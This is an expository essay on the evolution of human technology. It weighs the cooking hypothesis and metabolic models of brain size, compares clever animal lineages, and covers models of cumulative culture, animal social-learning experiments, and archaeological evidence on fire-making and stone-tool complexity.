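Fire may also have helped hominins feed a larger brain. Scientific American's *Early Humans Used Brain Power, Innovation and Teamwork to Dominate the Planet* describes this proposal by the primatologist Richard Wrangham. Heat softens food, alters its proteins and breaks down toxins, so the body gets more energy from it. Wrangham thinks cooking may explain why humans have large brains but small guts and small canine teeth.

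Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tested this idea by calculating how long hominins would have had to eat each day on a raw diet. They estimated three quantities:

- The brain uses 6 kcal a day for every billion neurons.
- The rest of the body uses 70 × B^0.75 kcal a day, where B is its weight in kilograms without the brain.
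- An hour of feeding provides 25.35 × M^0.526 kcal, where M is the animal's total weight. This formula comes from 11 species of living primates.

An animal with N billion neurons gets enough energy if it feeds for H hours a day, where

H × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × B^0.75 + 6N

A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons needs about 520 kcal a day for the brain and about 1,670 for the rest of the body. An hour of feeding provides about 237 kcal, so the person would have to feed for 9.2 hours a day. With a gorilla's 33 billion neurons, the same person would need about 8 hours, or about an hour and a quarter less.

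Growing a larger body would not solve the problem. Doubling an animal's weight increases the food it obtains per hour by 44% but the food its body needs by 68%. This could explain why gorillas have enormous bodies and fairly small brains. A gorilla whose brain made up 2% of its weight, as a human's does, would have another 122 billion neurons and need more than two extra hours of feeding a day.

Chimpanzees feed for an average of 6.8 hours a day, orangutans for 7.2 and gorillas for 7.8. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that early hominins with 30 to 40 billion neurons would have needed slightly more than 7 hours of feeding a day. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion, would have needed more than 8, and Neanderthals and modern humans more than 9. Gorillas sometimes feed for 10 hours, so 9 is not impossible. But orangutans lose weight when food is scarce, which suggests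 large apes already have little spare time for feeding. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that *Homo erectus* probably overcame this limit by cooking.

The model matches the feeding times of living apes fairly well, but this is weak support because the same feeding times went into the estimate of how much food a primate gets in an hour. The result for humans therefore depends on the assumption that hominins gathered food no faster than a plant-eating ape of the same weight.

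### Was cooking necessary?

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, argue that hominins gathered food much faster than that. Hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari and Tanzania forage for three to five hours a day and obtain 430 to 1,000 kcal an hour. At 500 kcal an hour, the equation in the paper gives about six hours of foraging a day for a 70-kilogram human, even assuming an active body that needs nearly 50% more energy.

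Feeding time therefore depends heavily on diet, but living hunter-gatherers are an imperfect comparison for *Homo erectus* because they have better tools and cook their food, which makes it quicker to chew. Their figures also measure time spent foraging, while the figures for apes measure time spent eating.

Several changes other than cooking could have increased the energy supply. National Geographic pointed out that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which alone might explain their small brains, and that animal protein and fat could have fed larger brains. The archaeologist Curtis Marean has proposed shellfish as a rich food for early humans on the South African coast. Cornélio and colleagues emphasize seeds, meat and stone tools, because hominins who cut or pounded their food would have needed to chew less.

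Their second objection is that brains grew too early. *Homo erectus* fossils from about 1.8 to 1.6 million years ago already had brains of around 860 to 900 cubic centimetres, about twice the size of an ape's, but the first strong evidence of controlled fire is only about 790,000 years old. Cornélio and colleagues also plotted brain volume over four million years and found that it rose fairly steadily, with no extra growth once fire appeared. Their graph is less convincing than the individual fossils because it places each species' largest brain at the species' earliest possible date, which can make large brains look older than they are.

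Defenders of the cooking theory can reply that early campfires may have left no recognizable traces. That is possible, but the theory then depends on fires for which there is no good evidence. Even a definite hearth would not prove that anyone cooked on it, since people also used fire for light, for warmth and to make stone easier to shape.

Cornélio and colleagues also fed mice either raw or roasted beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, and the mice on cooked meat ate slightly more. Rachel Carmody and colleagues had earlier found that cooking both meat and tubers helped mice gain weight. The new result casts doubt on the benefit for meat, but Cornélio and colleagues did not test tubers, and a four-day experiment in mice is limited evidence about hominins.

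Cooking was therefore probably not necessary for brains to start growing. It could still have helped support the largest brains in later hominins, for whom the evidence of fire is much better. Fire's role in pottery and metalworking doesn't depend on whether cooking helped brains grow.

### Six clever lineages compared

The table compares six groups of clever animals on the main traits that Wilson and Pinker list.

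| Animals | Way of handling objects | Lives on land | Weighs over 1 kg | Eats animals | Lives in groups | Controls fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Eight arms with suckers | No | Larger species | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Dolphins | Mouth only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elephants | Trunk, free while walking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Crows | Beak, with help from the feet | Yes | Largest species | Yes | Yes | No |
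| Parrots | Beak and grasping feet | Yes | Largest species | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Capuchins | Hands, partly free while walking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these traits evolved many times. Grasping appendages evolved separately at least four times, as octopus arms, elephant trunks, parrot feet and primate hands. Walking on two legs evolved separately in hominins and in the dinosaur ancestors of birds, but birds' front limbs became wings. All land vertebrates descend from fishes that came ashore about 400 million years ago, while insects and other invertebrates moved onto land separately. Only hominins are known to have controlled fire.

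Octopuses and dolphins fit Wilson's argument well, because they are clever but live where fire can't burn. Elephants and capuchins are harder to explain with it. Elephants are large, live on land in groups, and can grip objects with a trunk they don't need for walking. Capuchins have hands, eat meat and use stone tools. Both live where wildfires occur, yet neither has learned to keep a fire going.

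Defenders of the combination view can point out that elephants eat only plants. Capuchins usually walk on all fours and weigh only a few kilograms, less than the 10 to 100 kilograms that Wilson's later chapter gives for the ancestors of a technological species. These differences may matter, but they are easy to find once we know that neither animal built technology. Capuchins and elephants may instead lack the mental ability to use the traits they have. Their cortical neuron counts, far below the human average, are consistent with that.

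### Working backwards from humans

Wilson describes evolution as a maze in which each turn opens some routes and closes others. The descendants of pigs, for example, might one day live in the sea, but they will never fly. In Scientific American, the anthropologist Cadell Last accepts the maze but objects that one species' success cannot show that its route was the only one. Last agrees that a technological species probably needs a large body and some sort of grasping limb, but doubts that it must eat meat or use fire. On another planet, plants might provide more energy than meat does.

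Wilson's later chapter partly answers this objection by describing what each trait has to do. A technological species needs a portable source of intense energy, which could be something other than fire, and soft-tipped digits, which need not be human fingers. These requirements are easier to defend, but they can be met in more ways, which weakens the claim that a technological species is extremely improbable. Wilson guessed that another intelligent species probably exists within 250 light-years of the Sun, a region with about 260,000 star systems.

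The number of steps also doesn't show how improbable the whole route was, because, as Wilson says, each step depended on earlier ones. Once an animal has grasping hands and lives on the ground, it gains more from walking upright, and once it can carry things, fire is more useful to it.

Some of these traits are also more likely than others to have caused intelligence. Land, hands and upright walking came before large hominin brains. Hunting and fire may have come partly from intelligence, since outwitting an animal takes more thought than picking fruit. Cornélio and colleagues go further and argue that fire was most likely a consequence of sophisticated thinking. Pinker would reply that a trait can be both a cause and a consequence of intelligence. A slightly cleverer hominin gets more meat, which feeds a larger brain, which makes the next hunt more successful. Some comparisons between species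 support this view, finding that more intelligent animals tend to eat more meat, live in larger groups and have longer childhoods.

Metalworking requires fire, but if controlling fire takes unusual intelligence, the lack of fire isn't a separate explanation for why other animals with suitable bodies never developed technology. By Wilson's own account, chimpanzees and bonobos had taken all the same steps as *Homo erectus* except controlling fire. They have hands, live on land, hunt in groups and are large enough to carry a burning branch. Their bodies and surroundings allowed them to use fire, so what stopped them was probably their minds or their way of life.

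## Did group life and long childhoods start a self-reinforcing growth of culture?

A young chimpanzee learns nearly all its important foraging skills from its mother, while a human child can learn from parents, playmates and many other adults, over far more years. Several researchers think this difference helps explain why technology grew only in the human lineage. On their account, human ancestors came to have an unlikely combination of helpful traits, which produced a threshold by starting self-reinforcing feedback between culture and brains.

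### How foragers pay for a long childhood

In 2000 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues compared chimpanzees with three groups of hunter-gatherers: the Ache and Hiwi of South America and the Hadza of Tanzania. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) lists the four human traits that Kaplan's team emphasized. Humans live exceptionally long, and their children depend on adults for many years. People who are not having children themselves, such as grandmothers, help those who are. Men provide much of the food for women and children.

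Kaplan's team connected these traits to diet. Foragers specialize in foods that take more skill to obtain than most of what chimpanzees eat. Children only partly master those skills before they grow up, so they eat more than they produce for much of their childhood. Ache hunters bring home the most meat some time after their physical peak, apparently because hunting takes so long to learn. A later study found similar patterns among hunters in 40 societies.

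A calculation with invented numbers shows why parents need help. Suppose each child eats 1,000 kilocalories a day more than it gathers until it is 18, and a mother has a child every three years. She will eventually have six dependent children, who together need 6,000 kilocalories a day more than they gather. If she gathers 500 kilocalories an hour, a realistic rate for a hunter-gatherer, feeding them will add 12 hours to her working day.

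Other great apes avoid this problem by having children further apart. Their males provide no care and other females help very little, so a mother can support few young at once. The shortest interval between human births is nearly half as long as in other apes, although human children take longer to grow up. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argue that every species has a "grey ceiling", a brain size above which it would reproduce so slowly that it risked extinction, and that help from others raises this ceiling.

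A long childhood is also worthwhile only if adults live long enough to make up for the food they consumed as children. If the child in the example produces a surplus of 1,500 kilocalories a day from the age of 18, this will take 12 years. Someone who dies at 25 will have replaced less than 60% of the food. Late maturity therefore favours longer lives, which in turn make late maturity more worthwhile.

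Researchers disagree about who provided most of the help. Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues noticed that Hadza men hunted large animals and shared the meat, although they would have succeeded more often with small game. Hawkes suggested that the men were showing off to attract mates, and that grandmothers who dug up tubers did more to feed children. Richerson and Boyd doubt this, partly because Ache and Hiwi grandmothers produce little surplus food compared with men. Researchers also asked Ache hunters to choose between a band in which they would stand out and one in which other good hunters would bring their families more meat. Most single men chose to stand out, but men with dependent children overwhelmingly chose the meat. Grandmothers may still have been the main helpers earlier in human evolution, when children had smaller brains and needed less food.

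### Knowledge that nobody works out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge they inherit from others. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make edible by soaking and toasting it at length. Cyanide can do serious harm over the years in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who judged the recipe by taste might drop a step that seemed useless and slowly poison the family, so it is safer to copy the whole procedure without understanding it.

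Laboratory experiments support part of this argument. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes studies in which each person in a chain learned from the designs or solutions of those before them. The designs and solutions improved even when nobody understood why a change had helped, as long as people copied the more successful versions.

Pinker's theory gives more credit to individual reasoning. The armadillo hunt he describes probably involved both reasoning and inherited knowledge, since the hunters could have inherited the technique of smoking out a burrow, while one of them improvised with a knotted vine. Richerson and Boyd also think both matter, but at different times. When an innovation is new, few people have seen it, so copying spreads it slowly and individual discovery matters more. Once it is common, learners can compare it with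 the alternatives and copy whatever works best.

Richerson and Boyd conclude that without tools and techniques inherited from others, people could not get enough food to support large brains and long childhoods. But people need those brains and childhoods to learn the techniques. This feedback could explain why culture kept growing once it was under way, but it is harder to see how the growth started.

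### Why copying pays little at first

Boyd and Richerson described this start-up problem in 1996. The ability to copy complex skills is useful only if someone nearby has them. But if nobody can copy complex skills, the only skills around will be those that one person can invent alone, and these hardly need copying.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ability to copy requires a larger brain, which uses 10 extra units of food, and that a complex skill brings in 40 units. If a fraction p of the group has the skill and each learner observes one person at random, the ability brings in 40p units on average. That is more than the extra food the brain uses only if p is above 25%. As with hunting stags, a group in which everyone could copy would be much better off, but the first few copiers would be worse off than their neighbours.

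Andersson and Czárán (2023), in *The transition from animal to human culture*, add that poor copiers usually do better by finding their own solutions. Even good copiers may prefer to do this, because a solution invented on the spot will suit the circumstances, while a copied one may not.

Social learning can have more trouble getting started than surviving once it is common, but this problem is less serious if learners can observe many people. Denton, Ram and Feldman (2023) extended Boyd and Richerson's model in *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution*. They found that if the population is infinitely large and learners copy only the successful, the problem arises only when each learner observes few others. This is probably because someone who observes enough people will find even a rare expert.

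Hadza and Ache hunter-gatherer men see about 300 other men making tools during their lives, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. If one male in 100 knows a valuable technique, and encounters are random, a chimpanzee has an 18% chance of meeting an expert and a hunter-gatherer has a 95% chance. However, Denton and colleagues also found that the start-up problem can persist even when learners have more people to observe, if the population is finite, as every real population is, or if learners do not always copy the most successful.

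### Ways around the start-up problem

Group life could have improved for other reasons and made copying easier as a side effect. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that human ancestors first developed pair bonds, food sharing, weaker hierarchies and frequent movement between camps. These changes helped them find food and raise children, but also brought learners close to many skilled adults, which made accurate copying and teaching more useful.

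Chimpanzee hierarchies make it difficult to learn complicated tasks by watching, because a low-ranking animal often cannot stay close enough to a dominant one. Chimpanzees can learn to soak up water with moss by reusing discarded sponges, without watching anyone make one. But where mothers are tolerant, young chimpanzees do imitate, for example by carrying rocks as if they were babies. Migliano and Vinicius conclude that chimpanzees copy so inaccurately more because of hierarchy than because of any mental limit. Bonobos are a problem for the simplest version of this theory, because they are more tolerant than chimpanzees yet use tools less often. Migliano and Vinicius can reply that bonobos still have hierarchies and lack the other parts of the human way of life.

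Andersson and Czárán propose a different way around the problem, in which early hominins did not need to copy accurately. When a group splits, both halves inherit most of its customs. If 30 of its 50 members know how to crack large bones for marrow and the group splits evenly, each half must include at least five of them. A group might combine this custom with ways to find carcasses and keep rivals away from them. Groups with better combinations would grow and split more often, so the combinations could improve over generations even if each custom stayed simple enough for an individual to rediscover.

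Andersson and Czárán's simulation produced this kind of improvement, but it assumed that customs never spread between groups. They consider this assumption reasonable because outsiders would have had few close contacts to learn from. They also suggest that the process exists in living chimpanzees and bonobos, and that it went further in hominins because they exploited the carcasses of large animals. Their theory therefore replaces the precondition of accurate copying with that of a food source that rewards several customs at once.

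### How accurate does copying have to be?

If each person teaches a skill to one other person, and each learner copies it correctly with probability f, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − f) attempts to learn it, counting the one that fails.

| Chance of copying correctly | Average number of attempts | Chance of surviving 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 12% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 100 | 82% |

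When people copy a skill with 95% accuracy instead of 90%, they make half as many errors, so the skill lasts twice as long and they have twice as much time to improve it.

Real groups do better than a single chain because an expert can have several learners. If every expert has two, the number of experts will tend to grow when each learner's chance of success is above 50% and shrink when it is below. That makes 50% a true threshold, and complex skills are the most likely to fall below it. A learner who copies each step correctly 90% of the time will get all the steps of a ten-step skill right only 35% of the time. A group with two learners per expert could sustain skills of up to six steps at 90% accuracy per step, 13 steps at 95% and 68 steps at 99%. Steady improvements in copying can therefore have larger and larger effects on technology.

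Researchers had long argued that cumulative culture requires high-fidelity transmission. Lewis and Laland (2012) were the first to test the idea formally, in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. They modelled how groups gain skills by inventing and refining them and lose skills through imperfect transmission, and found that fidelity mattered most. The experiments with human chains support this finding, since people accumulate more improvements when they can use teaching or language. They also accumulate more in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected.

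However, accurate copying cannot be enough by itself, because house finches copy their songs almost perfectly yet have no technology. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that exact copying is fragile when circumstances vary, and that copying combined with trial and error may be more reliable. Someone learning to make a spear can test it and correct mistakes, so it may turn out well even if they misremember some of the teacher's movements.

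Accurate copying may also be harder to evolve than rough copying. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reports that low-fidelity copying can evolve even when learning alone is demanding and infrequent, and that it does best when skills are simple and problems are easy. If high-fidelity copying requires stricter conditions, this could explain why many animals learn from one another but so few accumulate knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* identifies this growing burden as a limit on further growth. A longer childhood would raise the limit by giving learners more time.

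### A simulation with 50 groups

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) combined many of these ideas in one simulation. It began with 50 groups of 10 individuals and ran for 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years at human rates of reproduction. Individuals started with tiny brains and no knowledge, and learned only by themselves. Mutations could change four traits: brain size, the tendency to copy, the tendency to copy adults other than the parent, and the ability to choose knowledgeable teachers.

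Each generation went through four stages:

1. **Birth.** Each individual had one parent. Groups with more knowledge could support more members, and knowledgeable adults could have more offspring.
2. **Learning.** The young either copied their parent or learned alone. They then had a second chance to learn alone or from another adult, which represented a longer childhood.
3. **Migration.** One individual in 10 moved to another group.
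4. **Survival.** Larger brains increased the risk of death, and knowledge reduced it.

Muthukrishna and colleagues varied four conditions between runs. *Fidelity*, the average fraction of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquired, ranged from 75% to 100%. The amount individuals could discover alone averaged between 10% and 90% of what their brains could hold. The *richness of the environment* was how much a given amount of knowledge improved survival. *Reproductive inequality* ranged from zero, where every adult had the same chance of reproducing, to high levels, where the most knowledgeable had most of the offspring.

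In the survival stage, an individual with brain size b and knowledge a died with probability

(b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ is the richness of the environment. Someone with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge had a 25% chance of dying. If the same brain was full, the chance fell to 9% when λ was 1 and 3% when λ was 2. Empty brains were therefore expensive, and full ones were much cheaper in a rich environment.

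Copying could also add knowledge, because learners varied around the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 10% of the average. At 75% fidelity, about one learner in 2,300 will know more than the teacher. At 85% fidelity, one in 26 will, and at 95%, three in 10. If the next generation can identify and copy these learners, knowledge will grow. A moderate increase in fidelity can therefore turn a slow loss of knowledge into steady growth.

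### How narrow were the conditions for growth?

In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, a population's culture counted as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. Under most combinations of conditions, cumulative culture never arose, and individuals continued to learn mainly by themselves. The simulation also showed the start-up problem, since cumulative culture needed a copying fidelity of nearly 100% when the population began with individual learners, but more than 85% was enough under a wide range of conditions when everyone began by copying.

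Individuals had to discover enough on their own to give others something worth copying, but not so much that they had little reason to copy each other. The environment also had to be rich enough for the benefits of knowledge to outweigh the demands of a large brain.

The best level of reproductive inequality was low but above zero. With complete equality, knowledgeable individuals had no more offspring than others, so selection for learning was weak. With too much inequality, large-brained individuals who learned on their own quickly took over. The group then lost the variation it needed to switch to copying, and often died out. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare the best level to that of societies in which most people form pairs.

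When all the conditions were met in the simulation, a feedback loop began. More knowledge supported larger groups, which gave learners more to copy, and this favoured larger brains and longer learning. The loop could start without any new mental ability appearing at that moment. Stout and Hecht asked why this feedback took hold only in humans. One possible answer, based on the simulation, is that other lineages never had all the conditions at the same time.

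The exact conditions depend on debatable assumptions. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that they "stacked the deck" against copying. Individuals who tended to copy, but not from adults other than their parent, could learn nothing in the second round, while individual learners got another try. This may be part of why copying had to be almost perfect. The simulation also held fidelity and reproductive inequality fixed during each run. In reality, a successful culture could change both, for example by raising fidelity through better teaching or reducing inequality through customs that encourage stable pairs. The small share of successful runs also can't be used to estimate how rare cumulative culture should be in nature, because it depends on which values the researchers chose to try.

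The researchers compared their simulation results with data on living animals. Among simulated species that relied mainly on copying, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, reasonably close to the 0.48 to 0.61 found in primates. The correlation between brain size and length of childhood was only 0.17, against 0.61 in primates, although the simulation's second round of learning corresponds more closely to adolescence than to childhood. The correlations are positive in both the simulation and primates, but this is only modest support for the model, because other theories also predict that large brains, large groups and long childhoods go together.

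### Does a different model give the same result?

Markov and Markov designed the model in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) before they read the 2018 paper. They represented knowledge as separate ideas that individuals could invent, learn and forget. Each idea took up some memory, more memory required a larger brain, and parents needed more food to raise a larger-brained child.

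At first nobody had any memory, so every new idea disappeared. Mutations sometimes increased memory, but this was a slight disadvantage while there was nothing to remember. Markov and Markov call this stage the "dormant phase". It ended when somebody with enough memory happened to invent a small, useful idea. Others then benefited from being able to learn it, so memory increased and more ideas survived. A population could therefore change very little for a long time and then change quickly, even though the rules stayed the same.

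The results depended on whether people could invent cooperative ideas, which helped a whole group obtain food, selfish ideas, which helped individuals take a larger share from their companions, or both. With only cooperative ideas, growth started only when groups competed strongly. With only selfish ideas, brains grew most when groups did not compete. With both kinds, growth started at every level of competition that Markov and Markov tried.

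When Markov and Markov doubled the average lifespan in their model to 52 years, the average individual knew 36 or 37 ideas instead of 16 or 17. Tripling the population also helped, but tripling the rate of invention did not make brains larger. They infer that a larger population helps mainly by providing more people to remember and pass on ideas. If so, the surplus food that supports long lives and large groups does more for culture than a few additional inventors would.

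The two models differ most on copying. In the basic version of Markov and Markov's model, individuals copied perfectly from the start and lacked only memory. Markov and Markov then started copying accuracy at zero and made accurate copying require a much larger brain. Growth still started in most of the situations they tested, and in some the chance of copying an idea successfully rose to about 90%. Growth therefore does not always require nearly perfect copying. One likely reason for the difference is that Markov and Markov's individuals never had to choose between copying and inventing, whereas in the 2018 simulation copying took time away from individual learning.

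Markov and Markov's model also leaves out an important part of human culture, because its individuals can't improve ideas or build on them. Culture in the model grew fast at first and then slowed down, whereas human technology has sped up. The model's brains eventually shrank slightly as small, efficient ideas replaced large ones. Markov and Markov suggest that something similar could explain why human brains have shrunk slightly since the late Old Stone Age.

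Denton and colleagues find that even when everyone already learns socially, average skill rises less if a population starts without cumulative culture, if it is finite, or if people choose whom to copy based partly on what is common. This suggests that a lineage could overcome the start-up problem and still accumulate little culture.

All three studies support the idea that knowledge is easier to accumulate once some has already accumulated. Both simulations of brain growth also show that feedback between brains and culture is possible, but they differ in whether it requires competing groups, nearly perfect copying, or an ability to choose good teachers. The models are therefore better evidence for the general pattern of self-reinforcing growth than for any one precondition of technology.

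### Can other animals learn what they could not invent?

Some researchers have argued that apes can learn only what they could have discovered alone, which would prevent their cultures from going beyond the abilities of an individual. On this view, apes notice where others find food or which objects they use, then work out the technique for themselves.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. The researchers left a box and about 75 balls in each of two enclosures for three months, and no chimpanzee succeeded. They left the boxes there for another eight months, with less careful monitoring, and found no ball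 in either.

They then trained one female from each group in eight short sessions and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned the skill. One of the 14 learned after watching nine successes, while a chimpanzee that never succeeded had watched 406. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner.

This is good evidence that the demonstrations helped, but the share of learning that came from watching others could have been anything from 18.5% to 100%. The researchers had also moved the box to the edge of the enclosure and supplied the peanuts by hand, so the trained chimpanzee was not the only change. The experiment could not show whether observers copied the sequence of actions or mainly learned that the ball and drawer mattered. Another study suggests there are limits to what chimpanzees can learn this way. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees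 do not socially learn how to make* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools, despite six types of help or demonstration.

Bumblebees passed a similar test in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To open a box and reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab. In three colonies without a trained bee, no bee opened a box in 12 or 24 days of access. The trained bees learned only after the researchers temporarily put an extra reward under the blue tab. But five of 15 observers learned the whole task from a trained bee without ever getting a reward for the first step.

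The bees may have learned in a simpler way than this suggests. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, and none of their five observers learned. All five successful observers had watched demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. Observers often followed closely enough to make nearly the same movement themselves, so they could have connected it directly with the reward without understanding that there were two steps or deliberately imitating.

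These experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn what they could not have invented, but a large difference between animal and human culture remains. In both experiments, people designed the solution and trained the first demonstrator, and no animal had to improve on it. In human culture, people improve on what they learn, and one generation's improvements become the next generation's starting point. Chimpanzees may have trouble building on what they learn even when they can copy, since those that already have a working method often ignore a better one.

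Homing pigeons improve on what they learn, at least when the goal stays the same. When researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair with an inexperienced bird, the pairs found increasingly efficient routes home. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that simulated navigators can do this without sophisticated thought or communication. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route alone, and a better route home does not create new problems to solve, as a furnace does by making metal tools possible.

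The growth of culture also depends on how generations overlap. In temperate regions, bumblebee colonies usually last only one generation, and the young queens that start new colonies have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Most of what the workers discovered would be lost every year, however well they copied one another.

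## Do tools, fossils and genes show one jump or many?

The threshold explanation predicts that technology changed when one mental capability appeared, while the conjunction explanation predicts that it changed when the last of several separate traits appeared. Archaeologists can partly test these predictions by dating tools, bones and hearths, and geneticists can estimate when mutations spread.

*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists 103 practices that first appeared in the Old Stone Age. Colagè and d'Errico dated each one from when it turns up consistently, which leaves out isolated and disputed early finds. Several of the dates in this table are theirs.

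| Development | Years ago | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Upright walking | By about 4 million | Some researchers see signs of it in fossils 6 to 7 million years old |
| First stone tools | 3.3 million | Some dispute the oldest finds; sharp flakes appear regularly from 2.6 million |
| Brains twice the size of an ape's | 1.8 to 1.6 million | Growth began earlier and continued afterwards |
| Use of fire | Perhaps 1.5 million | The first strong evidence is about 790,000 years old |
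| Composite tools, such as a stone point on a shaft | 500,000 | Tools with several attached parts appear regularly from 200,000 |
| Fire-making | 400,000 | It may have begun much earlier |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | Early skeletons lack some modern features |
| Ornaments | 140,000 | Pierced beads appear regularly from 80,000 |

Hominins were walking upright at least 700,000 years before they made the oldest known stone tools, and more than two million years before their brains reached twice the size of an ape's. Even the closest rows in the table are about 100,000 years apart, or some 4,000 generations. The features of the modern skeleton also appeared gradually and at different times, according to the textbook chapter *Modern Homo sapiens*.

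This order only weakly supports the conjunction explanation, because it also fits a threshold explanation in which one of these developments mattered and the rest merely came before or after it. A better test is whether technology itself sped up at a particular time.

### Using fire and making it

The oldest possible evidence of fire use comes from two open-air sites in Kenya. According to *The discovery of fire by humans*, one has burnt sediment and some stone tools altered by heat. The other has lumps of baked clay among tools and animal remains, but a natural fire nearby could have baked the clay. Even if hominins used fire there, they may have taken it from wildfires.

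Much better evidence that people could *make* fire came in December 2025 from Barnham in Suffolk, England. A team led by the British Museum found a patch of heated clay, flint hand axes shattered by heat, and two small pieces of iron pyrite, all more than 400,000 years old (University of Liverpool, *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought*, 2025). Striking pyrite with flint produces sparks. The science writer Josh Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, adds that the sediment showed repeated burning and that pyrite does not occur naturally in that landscape, so somebody probably brought it there.

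The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals. Barnham has no human fossils, but a skull from Swanscombe, another English site of about the same age, almost certainly belonged to an early Neanderthal.

Until then, the oldest confirmed fire-making was at Neanderthal sites in northern France about 50,000 years old, according to the Associated Press's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025). A single excavation made the earliest confirmed example eight times as old. Such evidence is easily lost because pyrite crumbles in humid air. Far more pieces have probably disintegrated than archaeologists have found, according to *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*.

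Traces of fire use can be just as hard to see. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, detected fire at a site with no visible signs of burning. Habitual use may still have come late, at least in Europe. *Organic geochemical evidence of human-controlled fires at Acheulean site of Valdocarros II* notes that the evidence from before about 528,000 years ago is indirect, with no sign of long-lasting fires or repeatedly used hearths.

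Making fire did not quickly lead to new materials. *Burn Selection*, a review of how fire shaped human evolution, dates stone tools that people improved by heating to between 174,000 and 72,000 years ago. Copper smelting came nearly 400,000 years after the fires at Barnham, so early fire-makers must still have lacked something else that metalworking required.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

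Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find when toolmaking became too complicated for one person to invent. They studied 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, and divided each into *procedural units*, which are like the steps in a recipe. A flake made in Ethiopia about 2.6 million years ago took three units.

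For comparison, Paige and Perreault needed stone tools that did not depend on cumulative culture. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) lists three sources: tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people chipped flint, and random flaking.

| Stone tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
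| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

For more than two million years, hominins made almost no stone tools more complicated than the baseline. Some researchers had dated cumulative culture to the first regular production of sharp flakes, 2.6 million years ago. These low counts suggest that date is too early, as does the conclusion of *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*.

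The number of steps needed to make tools increased greatly after 600,000 years ago. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that many tools from this period took more than 10 steps, so the evidence doesn't depend on a single longest sequence, which could be a fluke. The lower end of the range of step counts shows that simple tools remained in use.

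The number of steps in a skill can jump without an equal jump in ability. In the earlier example with two learners per expert, a six-step skill lasts if learners get each step right 89% of the time, and an 18-step skill lasts if they do so 96% of the time. Toolmakers who cut their error rate per step from 11% to 4% could therefore have sustained sequences three times as long. Better teaching, calmer groups or slightly better memory could each have produced that improvement.

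The date of 600,000 years ago is also only the latest possible one. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people may have built up knowledge of wooden structures, ropes or nets before then, but these would have left no trace.

### From watching to explaining

Colagè and d'Errico asked what kind of teaching each of their 103 practices would have required. For each practice, they scored 19 ways of passing on knowledge on a scale from 0 to 4, using archaeology, modern attempts to reproduce it, and studies of how people in traditional societies learn. They gave a 4 to the simplest type of contact between teacher and learner that would have been enough, and did the same for the timing of lessons. After consulting one to three specialists on each practice, they changed about 12% of the scores.

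Before two million years ago, learners could usually pick up a practice by watching from close by. From then until about 400,000 years ago, most new practices required an expert to demonstrate on purpose, for example by slowing down or exaggerating a movement. By about 300,000 years ago, the expert usually had to explain as well. Explanation without demonstration became important only after about 75,000 years ago.

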